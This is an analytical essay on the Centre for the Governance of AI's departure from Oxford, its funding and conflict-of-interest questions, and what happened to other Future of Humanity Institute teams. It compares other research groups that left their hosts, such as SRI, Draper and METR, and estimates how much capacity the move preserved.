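This change began before GovAI left Oxford. A member of the team wrote in June 2021 that most of its work had been fairly foundational, but that in the previous year or two it had done more research with concrete advice for policymakers. The 2021 list includes a guide to the powers the American government could use over AI. The field was maturing and governments had started to ask for help, so GovAI would probably have made the same change at Oxford, though perhaps more slowly.

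GovAI's researchers now take part directly in policymaking. Anderljung was a vice-chair in drafting the European Union's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. Others have worked on secondment in the British government and at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. GovAI also comments on AI companies' *safety frameworks*, which set out what risks the companies would consider unacceptable and how they will avoid them.

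GovAI's move to London in April 2025 suited this work. That November, Britain's AI minister and the Prime Minister's AI adviser, Jade Leung, spoke at an event in the new office. Leung had helped found and lead GovAI.

GovAI admitted that it had spent comparatively little time with American policymakers in 2024. It ran its first Washington fellowship in October 2025, and for 2026 it planned a permanent office there, a larger summer fellowship and a course for staff in Congress and the executive branch.

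Some broader research continues. Alan Chan and colleagues, for example, have proposed shared technical systems for AI agents, such as a way to link an agent to the person responsible for its actions. But GovAI has largely moved away from the speculative work that made it unusual in 2018. Longtermists who valued the group for asking questions nobody else asked may see that as a loss. Many more people can now ask those questions, though, and GovAI had spent years preparing for governments to take an interest, so it could hardly ignore that interest when it came.

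### Who pays for GovAI

GovAI's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its first large grant to GovAI after the group left Oxford was $2,537,600 over two years, according to Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — AI Field Building*. If that grant was part of the $3.8 million the new organisation raised in 2021, Coefficient Giving supplied two-thirds of the total.

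Its later share can be roughly estimated from Open Philanthropy's list of grants, which runs to February 2025, and a further $2.8 million listed in Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025).

| Year | Known large grants | GovAI's spending | Grants as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $3.0m | $3.9m | 77% |
| 2024 | $3.5m | $6.07m | 58% |
| 2025 (grants to June) | $6.2m | $11.9m | 52% |
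| Total | $12.7m | $21.9m | 58% |

The shares for single years are unreliable because GovAI did not spend each grant in the year it arrived. For instance, Open Philanthropy (2024) spread one $400,000 grant over two years. The total is more reliable, though it leaves out whatever remained of the first large grant in 2023 and any award after June 2025. The true share was probably between a half and two-thirds. GovAI says that most of its funding has come from Open Philanthropy, which is consistent with this estimate.

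Gifts from the other donors are much smaller or harder to measure. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)* records $756,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, nearly all of it as a pledge to match gifts from others. Longview Philanthropy, the Waking Up Foundation, the Fickel Family Foundation, the investor Frank Batten IV and several anonymous donors have also given large sums. Small donors gave just over $100,000 in 2023.

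A dominant funder has less power over a group than a host does. Coefficient Giving cannot stop GovAI from raising more money or from hiring with other funders' money, as the Faculty of Philosophy did to FHI. But GovAI would find it very hard to replace half its budget quickly, and its research team depends on constant recruitment. Of the 27 researchers on its staff list in November 2026, not counting Garfinkel, 16 were research scholars in one-year posts and another was a visiting fellow. If the money for new appointments ran out, well over half the research team could be gone in about a year, a danger FHI had also faced because of its short contracts.

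GovAI still relies on a few donors. It planned to hire a full-time fundraiser in 2024 and again in 2025 to reduce that reliance. Nobody on its 2026 staff list has that job title, although a head of community and partnerships may do some of the fundraising.

### The dispute over DeepMind

In June 2021, when GovAI still expected Dafoe to help lead it, a reader of the announcement objected that regulation of AI could affect the share price of DeepMind's owner, Alphabet. GovAI's research agenda included the question of when states should step in to control AI companies, and the reader asked how an organisation led partly by a DeepMind employee would handle it. The reader later withdrew a claim that Alphabet was legally obliged to maximise its share price, but the objection doesn't depend on that claim.

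A member of the team replied that people with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from the decision, for example if GovAI ranked AI companies on how responsibly they behaved. GovAI also wanted a mixed board and was not accepting money from private companies at the time. The reader urged it to rule out such money permanently, because even the hope of a future grant can influence people.

GovAI did not go that far. The policy it later published states that it does not "currently" accept donations from for-profit organisations, and that it will refuse any gift it thinks might compromise its work. It also asks anyone with a moderate or strong conflict of interest to stay out of the decision, and those with a strong conflict not to share their opinions on it.

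These rules work for a decision such as whether to publish a ranking, but they cannot do much about a study that nobody proposes because it would embarrass a colleague. Dafoe's change of role was probably a better safeguard. By the relaunch he was no longer going to run GovAI, though he then chaired its advisory board until 2024.

Two more of the five members of the board that GovAI formed in 2021, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were also directors of OpenAI until November 2023. For about two years, then, three of GovAI's five advisers held positions at DeepMind or OpenAI. A fourth, Ajeya Cotra, worked for GovAI's largest funder. None of the four current directors works for a leading AI developer or for Coefficient Giving.

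The public policy is out of date, however. In May 2026 it still described Effective Ventures as GovAI's sponsor and Dafoe as chair of the advisory board. GovAI may well have newer internal rules, since it now has a formal board and a general counsel, but outsiders cannot check them.

Dafoe's departure from the board did not end the wider problem. GovAI now advises AI companies on their safety frameworks, and its former fellows and staff have gone to Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. A researcher who hopes for a job at one of these companies might soften criticism of it without breaking any rule. GovAI also has indirect financial ties to Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants to GovAI, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Good Ventures, were early investors in the company.

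Some of GovAI's work still challenges the industry on subjects that a group that simply served the companies would probably have avoided. In 2025 its researchers criticised policies that let a company weaken its safeguards when a competitor releases a risky model. They also worked out how outsiders could check whether companies keep their safety promises.

### What GovAI gave up with the University

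GovAI is no longer an Oxford research centre, so it cannot train doctoral students, but it recruits people completing doctorates elsewhere. In May 2024 its team included one doctoral student at Frankfurt, one at an AI institute in Quebec and one at Oxford.

GovAI's strongest tie to Oxford came after the relaunch, when Trager moved there from California and became a director of the AI Governance Initiative. The connection could become awkward, because Open Philanthropy funds both organisations and they may want the same recruits. So far they seem to cooperate; Toby Ord, who works at the Initiative, published a paper with GovAI in 2025.

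GovAI has looser ties with its affiliates. In November 2026 it listed 26 of them, working in universities, think tanks, companies and government. Four work at Google DeepMind, and only two currently hold a position at Oxford. One of those two is Lewis Hammond, the researcher who learned from a university IT worker that FHI was closing.

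## What happened to the FHI teams that did not leave as a group

FHI's other teams are the closest available comparison to GovAI because they had the same parent institute and faculty and faced the same freeze, but none left as a group. None survived as a unit inside or outside FHI, although much of their work continued elsewhere.

The team sizes are approximate because FHI let its staff set up subgroups freely and some people belonged to more than one. Most of the end dates are also estimates, since FHI seems never to have announced the end of any team before the institute closed.

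### The Research Scholars Programme

In August 2020 the programme had 19 scholars, according to *What FHI’s Research Scholars Programme is like*, a post by its project manager. FHI had chosen nine from about 150 applicants for the first cohort and ten from about 250 for the second. It planned to take eight more in spring 2021.

Scholars received a salary for two years and could work on almost anything. Some wrote papers, while others advised governments on COVID-19 or built forecasting software. Several scholars, however, wanted more guidance, and one thought the programme had done more for their personal growth than for their career or impact.

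The programme also trained people for FHI's other teams. Ten scholars left in autumn 2020, and FHI's *Next steps for departing research scholars* lists the plans of eight. Three of the eight had jobs at FHI, one in the biotechnology team, one in the AI safety team and one managing the programme. Another, Ozzie Gooen, received $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund to run a new nonprofit, the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute.

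FHI planned to interview candidates for the third cohort of its scholars programme in early October 2020, shortly before the freeze. It is unclear whether these candidates could still come. FHI also ran a six-week summer fellowship in 2020, but did not open it to applicants in 2021. *Review of FHI's Summer Research Fellowship 2020* counts 27 fellows. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led the scholars programme, resigned in August 2021. The contracts of scholars who had arrived in early 2020 ended in early 2022, so the programme probably stopped running around then, or a year later if the third cohort did arrive.

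Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme* records £1.3 million in May 2020 for hiring future scholars, so lack of money was not the problem.

Nobody appears to have restarted FHI's Research Scholars Programme elsewhere. GovAI's research scholar posts have a similar name and purpose, but they last one year, and the topics listed in Fundit's *GovAI Research Scholar* all concern AI. FHI's scholars had also worked on pandemics, moral uncertainty and molecular manufacturing. In Future of Humanity Institute's *Research Scholars Programme*, the organisers expected more of the programme's value to come from its environment than from its formal structure. If they were right, copying the structure at another organisation would have recovered only the smaller part of that value.

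### Biosecurity

FHI's biosafety team, which also called itself the Biosecurity Research Group, studied pandemics and biological weapons that could threaten civilisation. It had at least four members in 2019. *UK Government’s approach to emerging infectious diseases and bioweapons*, by Nelson, Bonsall and colleagues, had fifteen authors. Four were from FHI, and three of those four also had a post or affiliation elsewhere.

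The biosecurity team was trying to grow when the freeze began. In October 2020 the Future of Humanity Institute was recruiting biosecurity researchers, and Cassidy Nelson, a former research scholar, had recently become the team's acting co-lead. Nelson and Lewis argued in *Proposal for a New UK National Institute for Biological Security* (2020) that Britain should prepare for accidental and deliberate outbreaks as well as natural ones.

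Members of FHI's biosecurity team were still publishing in 2021, but it is unclear how long they kept working together after that. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, took up some of their policy work. It had already published *Future Proof* (2021), a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, and three of the report's eleven authors came from the team. The think tank's *Our Team* page later listed Nelson as head of biosecurity policy.

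In this case, one person joined an existing organisation. This kept the policy work going, but no single organisation seems to have taken on the team's wider research. Some of the team's projects had never depended on FHI. For example, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Biosecurity Research Group*, the group directed the safety system of iGEM, an international genetic engineering competition, and that system could presumably continue without FHI.

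### Technical AI safety

In its update for the first quarter of 2020, the Future of Humanity Institute (2020) reported new work on technical AI safety by three of its researchers, Michael Cohen, Ryan Carey and Stuart Armstrong. The group also included Owain Evans, and a former scholar joined in the autumn.

These researchers did not work as one close team. Cohen and Carey had written their papers with people at DeepMind and at universities in Australia, Canada, the Czech Republic and the United States. Researchers can usually keep such collaborations when they change employers, so breaking up this group probably did less damage than ending the scholars programme.

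The group dispersed gradually, with no clear end date. Armstrong co-founded a start-up that is trying to develop safe AI. According to Ough, major AI developers still use a truthfulness test that Evans built with two research scholars. Katja Grace led a well-known FHI survey of AI experts in 2017, and AI Impacts, the research group where she worked, ran new versions in 2022 and 2023.

The freeze may not have been the main reason for this group's decline. AI companies wanted people with the group's skills, and FHI had to keep to Oxford's pay scales, so it could easily have lost much of the group even if it had been free to hire. Jan Leike, for example, worked at FHI before going on to lead alignment research at OpenAI.

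### Digital minds

A *digital mind* is an artificial system, such as an advanced AI or an emulated brain, that might be conscious or matter morally for its own sake. FHI had published on the subject for years, but it started a programme, led by Robert Long, only after the pandemic began. The small team formed during FHI's decline, so the freeze did not prevent every new project.

Patrick Butlin, Long and others published the programme's best-known paper in 2023. They checked whether existing AI systems had features that neuroscientific theories associate with consciousness.

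The programme had ended at FHI by April 2024, but the work continued almost without a break. *Digital Minds* (Mogensen, Saad and Butlin, 2024) listed research questions for the field less than three months after the closure. Long founded Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies the welfare of AI systems, and Butlin later joined him. None of FHI's other remaining teams came as close to re-forming.

The field has also grown in places with no obvious link to Long's team. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Cambridge Digital Minds* announces an initiative at Cambridge led by the social scientist Lucius Caviola. The initiative would probably exist even without FHI's digital minds programme, so it is weak evidence that the programme's capacity survived.

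### What Bostrom and Sandberg did next

FHI's original subject was *macrostrategy*, as it later called the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term prospects. Around 2020, the main senior researchers in this area were Nick Bostrom, Anders Sandberg, Toby Ord, Cotton-Barratt and the engineer Eric Drexler. Bostrom, Sandberg and Ord were still at FHI when it closed.

Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm. His programme at FHI, Grand Futures, had tried to work out the physical limits of what civilisations could achieve. He was giving seminars on his book about these limits in early 2020, and the book was still unpublished when Ough wrote about FHI's closure.

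Bostrom told Ough that the closure was a relief, because he had expected the faculty to let the institute "bleed out". He had just published *Deep Utopia*, about how people might find meaning if advanced AI goes well. He thinks it may be his last book, since books take years and he expects AI to match human abilities soon. He founded and now works at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, but he does not seem to have rebuilt FHI's group there.

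Ord moved to the Oxford Martin School, and Drexler still works on AI strategy. All four still work on the same subjects but no longer share an institute. Sandberg recalls that before the pandemic he often failed to reach his office because colleagues drew him into research conversations on the way. At FHI's wake, Ord suggested that perhaps nothing would replace that kind of organisation, and that perhaps this was acceptable.

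### Three kinds of outcome

| Team or programme | Size around 2020 | When it stopped working as a team at FHI | Where the work went | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | FHI's largest team | Left in 2021 | GovAI itself | Continued as a unit |
| Biosecurity | At least 4 | Unclear; members still publishing in 2021 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience, for some policy work | Dispersed but work continued |
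| Technical AI safety | At least 4 | Gradually; no clear date | A start-up, AI Impacts and outside collaborators | Dispersed but work continued |
| Digital minds | Not yet started | By April 2024 | Eleos AI and other researchers | Dispersed but work continued |
| Macrostrategy | About 5 senior researchers | April 2024 | Mimir Center, Macrostrategy Research Initiative, Oxford Martin School | Dispersed but work continued |
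| Research Scholars Programme | 19 scholars | Probably 2022 or 2023 | No direct successor | Ended |

In the middle category, much of the digital minds work came back together under its former leader, but biosecurity research no longer had a shared institution.

### Whether dispersal destroyed capacity or spread it

Sandberg writes that the departures after 2020 built "an impressive alumni network and ecosystem of new nonprofits" but "severely reduced the Institute". The freeze only partly explains the nonprofits. Gooen, for instance, had his grant before the freeze began and left when his time as a scholar ended. FHI had also always meant to develop neglected subjects and then hand them over to others.

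After 2020 FHI kept losing people but could seldom replace them. It had planned three cohorts of scholars between October 2018 and spring 2021, or one about every fifteen months. At that rate it would have started two more before April 2024. With eight scholars in each cohort and two years of training per scholar, that would have been 32 years of training in total. GovAI trained 72 fellows from 2022 to 2024, but for only three months each, or 18 years in total. Some of the people who might have become FHI scholars must have trained elsewhere, though few programmes offered two years to explore any subject.

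Carrick Flynn, the former administrator, was more positive about FHI's legacy. In a comment on Sandberg's report, he wrote that dozens of organisations now carry on FHI's work and that its mission "is safe now". He added that FHI had once been mostly alone in this work, which might have ended if FHI had closed then. This suggests that closing FHI ten years earlier would have done much more damage, because researchers who left would have had few places to go.

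In a personal reflection quoted in the same discussion, Sandberg hoped that having many separate institutes would provide "metapopulation resilience". In ecology, a metapopulation is a set of separate populations of one species, and the set can survive even if one population dies out. He also thought FHI's members may have shared a view of the world that needed more criticism, which independent groups could supply. But he believed people need a closely connected organisation to develop substantial ideas, and the dispersal destroyed the one at FHI.

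Flynn and Sandberg both cared about FHI and had reason to look for some good in its end, but what happened to the teams mostly supports their view on established researchers. The people who led FHI's research generally continued it elsewhere. The dispersal did much more harm to FHI's ability to train newcomers and let them work on subjects without an obvious home.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

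GovAI had advantages unrelated to leaving. It was FHI's largest team, unless the scholars programme counts as one, so it could lose several people and still function. Funding for AI governance was rising fast, many of GovAI's members already worked outside Oxford, and Ben Garfinkel was ready to take over. GovAI might therefore have done better than the other teams even if it had stayed.

The biosecurity team is probably the closest match to GovAI. It also advised governments and had outside collaborators, and the pandemic had made its subject much more prominent. Open Philanthropy's large 2018 award had covered biosecurity as well as AI. But the team was apparently much smaller than GovAI, and nobody is known to have tried to move it out of Oxford as a unit. Its dispersal therefore does not show that a separation would have succeeded.

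The effect of the freeze is easier to see in the scholars programme, because it had money and far more applicants than places. But the programme would have been hard to move, because it relied on FHI's senior researchers for supervision and conversation, and most of them wanted to stay at Oxford.

GovAI's departure may also have harmed the teams that stayed. FHI lost many of the colleagues who had attended its seminars and worked with its scholars, which could have encouraged others to leave. If so, comparing GovAI with those teams overstates how much GovAI gained by leaving, because part of the difference is due to the harm its departure did to them. The harm was probably modest at first, since GovAI stayed in the same building.

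There are too few teams to separate all these influences. The clearest difference is that the teams still inside FHI usually could not replace people who left, whereas GovAI, which also lost staff to AI companies after 2021, could recruit and train successors.

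## Separations from other hosts

FHI's teams all had the same host, so comparing them with GovAI shows little about how groups fare when they leave other hosts. Seven other cases give some evidence on this, all but one involving American hosts. Six of the groups left, including a parapsychology laboratory and two large military contractors. The seventh, at Stanford University, stayed until the university cut it back.

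### A parapsychology laboratory at Duke

In 1930 J. B. Rhine, a botanist turned psychologist, began testing students at Duke University in North Carolina for telepathy and other forms of extrasensory perception. His Parapsychology Laboratory opened there in 1935. Like FHI, it got most of its money from outside the university, in this case from private donors. Duke provided offices and paid the director and secretaries. According to NCpedia's *Rhine Research Center*, the laboratory soon had more money for research and graduate students than most other branches of the university. Many psychologists disliked Rhine's taste for publicity and distrusted his early results, which did not seem replicable.

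Duke University's *Guide to the Parapsychology Laboratory Records, 1893-1984* (2009) links the decline in the university's support to the loss of two protectors, the chair of psychology, who died in 1938, and Duke's president, who died in 1940. From the early 1940s Rhine tried to establish a permanent institute at Duke, but he never succeeded. In 1947 the laboratory left the psychology department and became a separate unit of the university, similar to the move FHI's senior staff later discussed. The laboratory was then independent of the psychologists, but its future was still not secure.

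In 1962 Rhine started an outside charity, the Foundation for Research on the Nature of Man. Psi Encyclopedia's *JB Rhine*, a sympathetic account, names Chester Carlson, the founder of Xerox, among the foundation's donors. When Rhine retired in August 1965, Duke closed the laboratory and its work moved to the foundation. Rhine took the laboratory's endowment and set up in buildings across the street from the campus. Unlike FHI's second base, the foundation succeeded. It had three years to prepare, a rich donor and space for staff.

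It is less clear that Duke forced Rhine out. The encyclopedia entry *Institute for Parapsychology* reports that Duke ended its sponsorship before Rhine's new institute began in 1962. But the laboratory stayed at Duke until 1965, and Duke University's guide records that in 1962 the university was considering support on a smaller scale. Rhine's age may have mattered as much as Duke's reluctance. He evidently didn't want a permanent break, since he raised with Duke's president the idea of rejoining the university as late as 1979, the year before he died.

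J. G. Pratt, Rhine's most important colleague, who handled much of the laboratory's daily work, resigned in 1963, partly over the decision to leave Duke, and became a professor at the University of Virginia. Rhine also struggled to find a successor. Walter Levy, the young director of the new institute, resigned after admitting he had falsified experiments, as Time's *The Psychic Scandal* reported, and Rhine had to take charge again in 1975.

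The organisation still exists as the Rhine Research Center, but it is tiny. Its tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Rhine Research Center Inc*, show that it spent $210,701 in 2024, including about $93,000 on salaries. From 2012 to 2014 it owed more than it owned. In 2019 it was working from an office park, according to The 9th Street Journal's *‘This Is a Target-Rich Environment’* (2019). It lost those premises in 2025 and had not found new ones when Psi Encyclopedia's *Rhine Research Center* described it. It still publishes its journal and teaches courses online.

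A group can survive for sixty years after leaving its host and still lose most of its capacity, as Rhine's parapsychology laboratory did after leaving Duke. Leaving probably wasn't the main cause, because few scientists now take parapsychology seriously and the laboratory would have had the same problem on campus. Without Rhine's foundation, Duke might well have let the laboratory end with his career. If so, leaving did save the organisation, but only a small centre remains.

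### Two military laboratories

Stanford gave up the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) and MIT gave up its Instrumentation Laboratory, later the Draper Laboratory, during the Vietnam War because students and some faculty objected to their military research. Neither organization was short of money when it left.

SRI was already a separate corporation, which Stanford had set up in 1946 to do contract research for industry. *The Cold War and American Science* (Leslie, 1993) covers SRI's history. By 1965, roughly 64% of its revenue came from military contracts. By 1968, it had 1,500 professional staff, 1.5 times the size of Stanford's faculty. Its studies of chemical weapons and counterinsurgency had made it an obvious target for protesters.

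That October, Stanford's president appointed a committee to examine the relationship. Stanford University's *Guide to the Stanford-SRI Study Committee Records* lists five faculty members, five students and two presidential appointees on the committee. Most members wanted to sell SRI to itself, with a ban on research they considered morally offensive. A radical minority wanted Stanford to take control of SRI and change what it did. SRI's staff disliked both proposals, and a poll found considerable support among them for separating completely. On 13 May 1969 the trustees voted to separate SRI from Stanford without restrictions, arguing that special restraints would cripple a first-rate research organisation.

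SRI would pay Stanford 1% of its gross operating revenue, apparently each year, until the total reached $25 million. At its 1969 revenue of $58 million, that meant $580,000 a year, and full payment would have taken 43 years. Because the payments depended on revenue, Stanford would receive its money sooner if SRI grew, and SRI would owe less in years when it earned less. A charity funded by grants would struggle to offer its host similar terms, because few donors would want part of each gift to go to a former host.

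Stanford's Systems Techniques Laboratory, another target of the protests, offers a rough comparison with SRI because it remained part of the university. In April 1969 the academic senate effectively banned classified research on campus, and by the autumn the laboratory had shut. Twenty-five of its staff moved to SRI, taking $800,000 in contracts with them, and six more went into business for themselves. SRI continued to do classified military work. This is some of the better evidence from these cases that leaving can preserve a programme, but it is imperfect because SRI was separately incorporated and had its own headquarters, so the senate's rules might not have applied to it even if it had stayed.

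After the laboratory closed, at least 31 people carried on elsewhere. Most of them stayed together because a large organisation a few miles away wanted both them and their contracts. FHI's researchers had no single employer like that to go to in 2024.

MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory had designed guidance systems for missiles and the Apollo spacecraft. Its founder, Charles Stark Draper, challenged a new MIT policy on war research and retired as director in October 1969, according to The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* (1969). In May 1970, MIT's president announced that the university would give up the laboratory. He said the decision rested heavily on the previous October's decision to bar the laboratory from military research, according to The Harvard Crimson's *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs*.

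The separation then took more than three years. Draper Laboratory (2019) gives 1 July 1973 as the date it became an independent nonprofit. The Instrumentation Laboratory was far larger than GovAI, employing up to 2,000 people at its peak. Draper evidently came out of retirement to serve as the new organisation's president for two years.

MIT's objection to military research was selective. It kept its other defence laboratory, Lincoln, and still has a strong academic relationship with Draper, according to The Tech's *Some Notes on Recent Protests at MIT* (2024). In 1980, *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection*, by the student journalist Elizabeth Wiltshire, reported that many scholars around MIT still had links with the laboratory and described nuclear guidance as its main priority. The protesters had got the laboratory out of MIT without changing what it did. The lasting links are encouraging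 for a group worried about leaving its host, since they suggest that even a bitter separation need not end collaboration with former colleagues.

Both organisations have lasted. SRI had 2,600 staff and annual revenue of $70 million when Time's *The Magician And the Think Tank* described it, and it still operates as SRI International. The Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Draper Lab, Massachusetts* puts Draper's staff at around 1,400.

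The successes of SRI and Draper are a poor guide for a group like GovAI, because the American military needed their work and would pay for it wherever they were based. A small group that depends on donations has no such customer. Rhine's laboratory, which also depended on donors, is a closer comparison.

### Recent separations in AI research

Three AI research groups have left nonprofit hosts since 2022, and none is known to have been escaping a hostile one.

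METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that tested what AI systems could do on their own. On 19 September 2023 the team announced that it planned to leave ARC in the coming months, and on 4 December it announced that it was becoming a standalone nonprofit under the name METR. The team described its time at ARC as an "incubation period", which suggests that both sides had long expected it to leave. ARC continued its theoretical research, and METR now tests the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities.

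Epoch AI studies trends in AI development. Seven people founded it in 2022, including Lennart Heim, who also worked at GovAI. According to its founding announcement, the think tank Rethink Priorities was its fiscal sponsor. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* describes it as a tax-exempt nonprofit in its own right, but it is unclear when its status changed or who first proposed the change. Epoch was never a team inside another research group, so leaving its sponsor was more like GovAI's exit from Effective Ventures than GovAI's exit from Oxford.

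Open Philanthropy gave Epoch about $13.2 million between June 2022 and April 2024, and other donors gave $1.2 million in January 2025. With that much money, Epoch would probably have done well under either arrangement. According to the *Epoch Impact Report 2025*, Epoch's projects that year included tracking the construction of large data centres from satellite images and building permits.

Another AI policy group, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), instead kept Rethink Priorities as its sponsor. IAPS's *Governance* explains that Rethink Priorities' staff run IAPS's operations and that IAPS answers to Rethink Priorities' board. IAPS therefore depends on its sponsor much as GovAI depended on Effective Ventures, but it does not have to run its own administration.

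Arq is the newest of the three. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, had spent two years building a team to work on advanced AI. Its board decided to move that work into a new foundation, Arq, under Max Reddel. CFG's reason, given in *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*, was that such a fast-moving field deserves its own institution. The announcement seems to date from late 2025 or 2026, since a later CFG news list places it above an event from 2025.

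CFG, the host, made the decision to separate and promised Arq financial and operational independence. A host would seldom publicise a quarrel with a departing team, so the stated reason may not be the only one. CFG plans to keep working on AI alongside biotechnology, neurotechnology and climate interventions, so it and Arq could approach the same officials and donors. It is too early to judge how either will do.

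### The Stanford Internet Observatory

The Stanford Internet Observatory studied the abuse of social media, including false claims about elections. It had operated for about five years when Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported in June 2024 that Stanford was winding it down. The observatory's founding director, Alex Stamos, had left the previous November. Stanford had not renewed the contract of its research director, Renée DiResta, and another contract had run out. Others on the eight-person team had been told to look for jobs elsewhere.

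Conservative groups sued the team three times, alleging that it had colluded with the federal government to censor speech, and a Republican-led committee in Congress demanded its documents. Stanford spent millions of dollars on legal defence. Platformer inferred that the university had decided the Observatory was more trouble than it was worth.

Stanford disputed this, saying that the Observatory's work was continuing under new leadership. *Stanford University says Internet Observatory, which engaged in election-time censorship, will stay* (The College Fix, 2024) quotes a statement in which the university denied dismantling the group "as a result of outside pressure" and pointed to funding problems. Both explanations could be partly right, because political attacks can frighten donors as well as universities. In a statement that NPR (2024) published, Stamos and DiResta thanked Stanford for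 defending their work and hoped it would support the remaining staff. Like GovAI in June 2021, they had good reason to be polite because they still had colleagues inside the university.

Much of the Observatory's programme survived, but its election research ended. The child safety research was to continue under Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who ran another laboratory, and the journal and annual conference also continued. The journal had a separate grant from the Omidyar Network, which may have helped protect it. A group that cannot leave its host might likewise find separate funding for the work it most wants to keep.

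The Observatory lost staff much as FHI did, because its university did not renew their contracts. But leaving Stanford earlier might have made the group more likely to fail, even though Stanford eventually cut it back. The researchers would probably have been sued anyway, and an eight-person nonprofit could not easily have paid legal bills of that size. A team whose work attracts lawsuits should work out how much its host's lawyers and insurance are worth before leaving.

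### Comparing the cases

The years in the table are those in which each separation took effect, as far as anyone outside can tell.

| Group and host | Who started the separation, and why | What moved | The host afterwards | The group's latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhine's laboratory, Duke (1965) | Rhine prepared for it as Duke's support weakened; his retirement set the date | Research programme, endowment and journal | Carried on; bought the group's buildings in 2002 | Very small; without premises since 2025 |
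| SRI, Stanford (1970) | Stanford's trustees, after protests; many staff also wanted to leave | The whole institute and its contracts | Carried on | Operating as SRI International |
| Draper, MIT (1973) | MIT, after protests | The whole laboratory | Carried on; kept its other defence laboratory | Operating; about 1,400 staff |
| METR, ARC (2023) | The group announced it as the end of an incubation period | The team that tested AI models | Carried on with theoretical research | Independent; tests leading AI models |
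| Epoch AI, Rethink Priorities (after 2022) | Unclear | The whole organisation | Carried on; sponsors IAPS | Independent |
| Arq, CFG (2025 or 2026) | CFG's board, to give the field its own institution | The advanced AI portfolio | Carried on, with some AI work | Newly founded |
| Internet Observatory, Stanford (none) | Nobody; Stanford cut the group back in 2024 | Child safety work, to another Stanford laboratory | Carried on | Much reduced; journal and conference continued |

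A group that did well after leaving its host shows that independence can work. But because all the hosts survived, these cases cannot show that leaving saved the group. METR and Epoch are the clearest examples, since both had willing donors and their hosts seem not to have wanted to close them.

A thriving host can still close a group, as Oxford did with FHI, so it is more useful to compare these cases by what each host would have done had the group stayed. Duke would probably have shrunk or closed Rhine's laboratory. Stanford and MIT would probably have kept their laboratories in some form but stopped much of the military work, so leaving did more to preserve that work than to save the laboratories. The three recent AI groups resemble GovAI most in subject and funding, but they seem to have faced no such threat, so they are the weakest evidence about leaving a host that might close or restrict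 a group.

In at least three of the six separations in the table, the host's governing body made the decision. Rhine is the only leader listed who clearly set up an outside organisation years before he needed it, whereas GovAI had only considered doing so.

### Survivorship bias

All six groups that left still exist in some form, but that is no evidence that separations usually succeed, because groups that failed are harder to find (*survivorship bias*). Draper Laboratory published a history for its 25th anniversary, and the Rhine Research Center files public tax returns. A group that separates from its university and soon runs out of money may leave only a defunct website and a line on a few people's CVs.

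The effect can be large. Suppose 20 groups leave their hosts and 12 still exist ten years later. If someone looking for examples finds all 12 survivors but only 2 of the 8 failures, the success rate appears to be 86% (12 of 14) instead of 60%. These numbers are invented because nobody seems to have counted how many research groups fail after leaving their hosts.

A failure can come to light by luck, as an example from parapsychology shows. Charles Honorton directed another laboratory in that field, the Psychophysical Research Laboratories. When it closed, its records and equipment went to Rhine's institute, according to Psi Encyclopedia's history of that institute. If no surviving institute in the field had wanted them, the closure would have left fewer traces.

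Groups that stayed with their hosts and prospered are missing too. Little is written about them, whereas the closure of a well-known institute like FHI produces news stories, memoirs and long online arguments. This makes staying look more dangerous than it is, just as the missing groups that left and failed make leaving look safer. Anyone who reads mainly about famous cases will therefore tend to overrate leaving.

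Even if all the records survive, comparing groups that leave with groups that stay has a further problem. A team usually leaves only if it has a capable leader and a donor ready to fund it, and such a team would have better prospects anywhere. GovAI had both, as did Rhine and Epoch.

A complete count of one kind of group avoids part of the problem, because it includes the groups that stayed open. Duke University's *Evaluation of Interdisciplinary Research Centers Results in Sunsetting of Three Units* reports that a faculty committee evaluated 27 research centres in 2025 and that the university decided to close three units, or about 11%. This is not a yearly rate, since the review was part of a wider reorganisation and Duke may not repeat it for a long time. It also doesn't measure a group's chances outside its host.

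To estimate those chances, someone would need to list groups as they left their hosts and check on all of them years later. They could start with a large funder's grant records, or with the projects that Effective Ventures released, since a full list of those projects would include any that later failed.

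## Estimating how much capacity the departure preserved

If GovAI had stayed at Oxford, it would probably have had about three employees by early 2024 instead of about 20. Other organisations would perhaps have done half of the missing work. On those guesses, leaving preserved the equivalent of about ten posts, or about seven if there was an even chance that GovAI would have left a year later anyway. Nearly all of this came from avoiding the freeze. The closure alone would have eliminated only one or two posts, because so few people would have been left.

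### How the estimate works

Let *N* be the number of staff GovAI had in early 2024, and *R* the number who would have remained if it had stayed. The freeze would then have prevented *N* − *R* posts. Some of that work would have happened anyway, because other organisations would have received the money and hired the people. The *replacement share*, *r*, is the fraction they would have done. The *R* people still at FHI in April 2024 would have lost their jobs, and the survival share, *s*, of their work would have continued elsewhere. Leaving therefore preserved

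(1 − *r*)(*N* − *R*) + (1 − *s*)*R*

posts. The left-hand term is the gain from escaping the freeze, after allowing for replacement, and the right-hand term is the gain from escaping the closure. The survival share applies to people who were already working together, whereas the replacement share applies to people GovAI would never have hired.

### Starting from the ten people at the relaunch

A rough version of the estimate starts from the ten people GovAI named in October 2021 and makes these assumptions:

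- All ten would otherwise have stayed on Oxford's payroll.
- FHI could not hire anyone to replace those who left.
- One person in five left each year.
- Early 2024 was 2.3 years after the relaunch.
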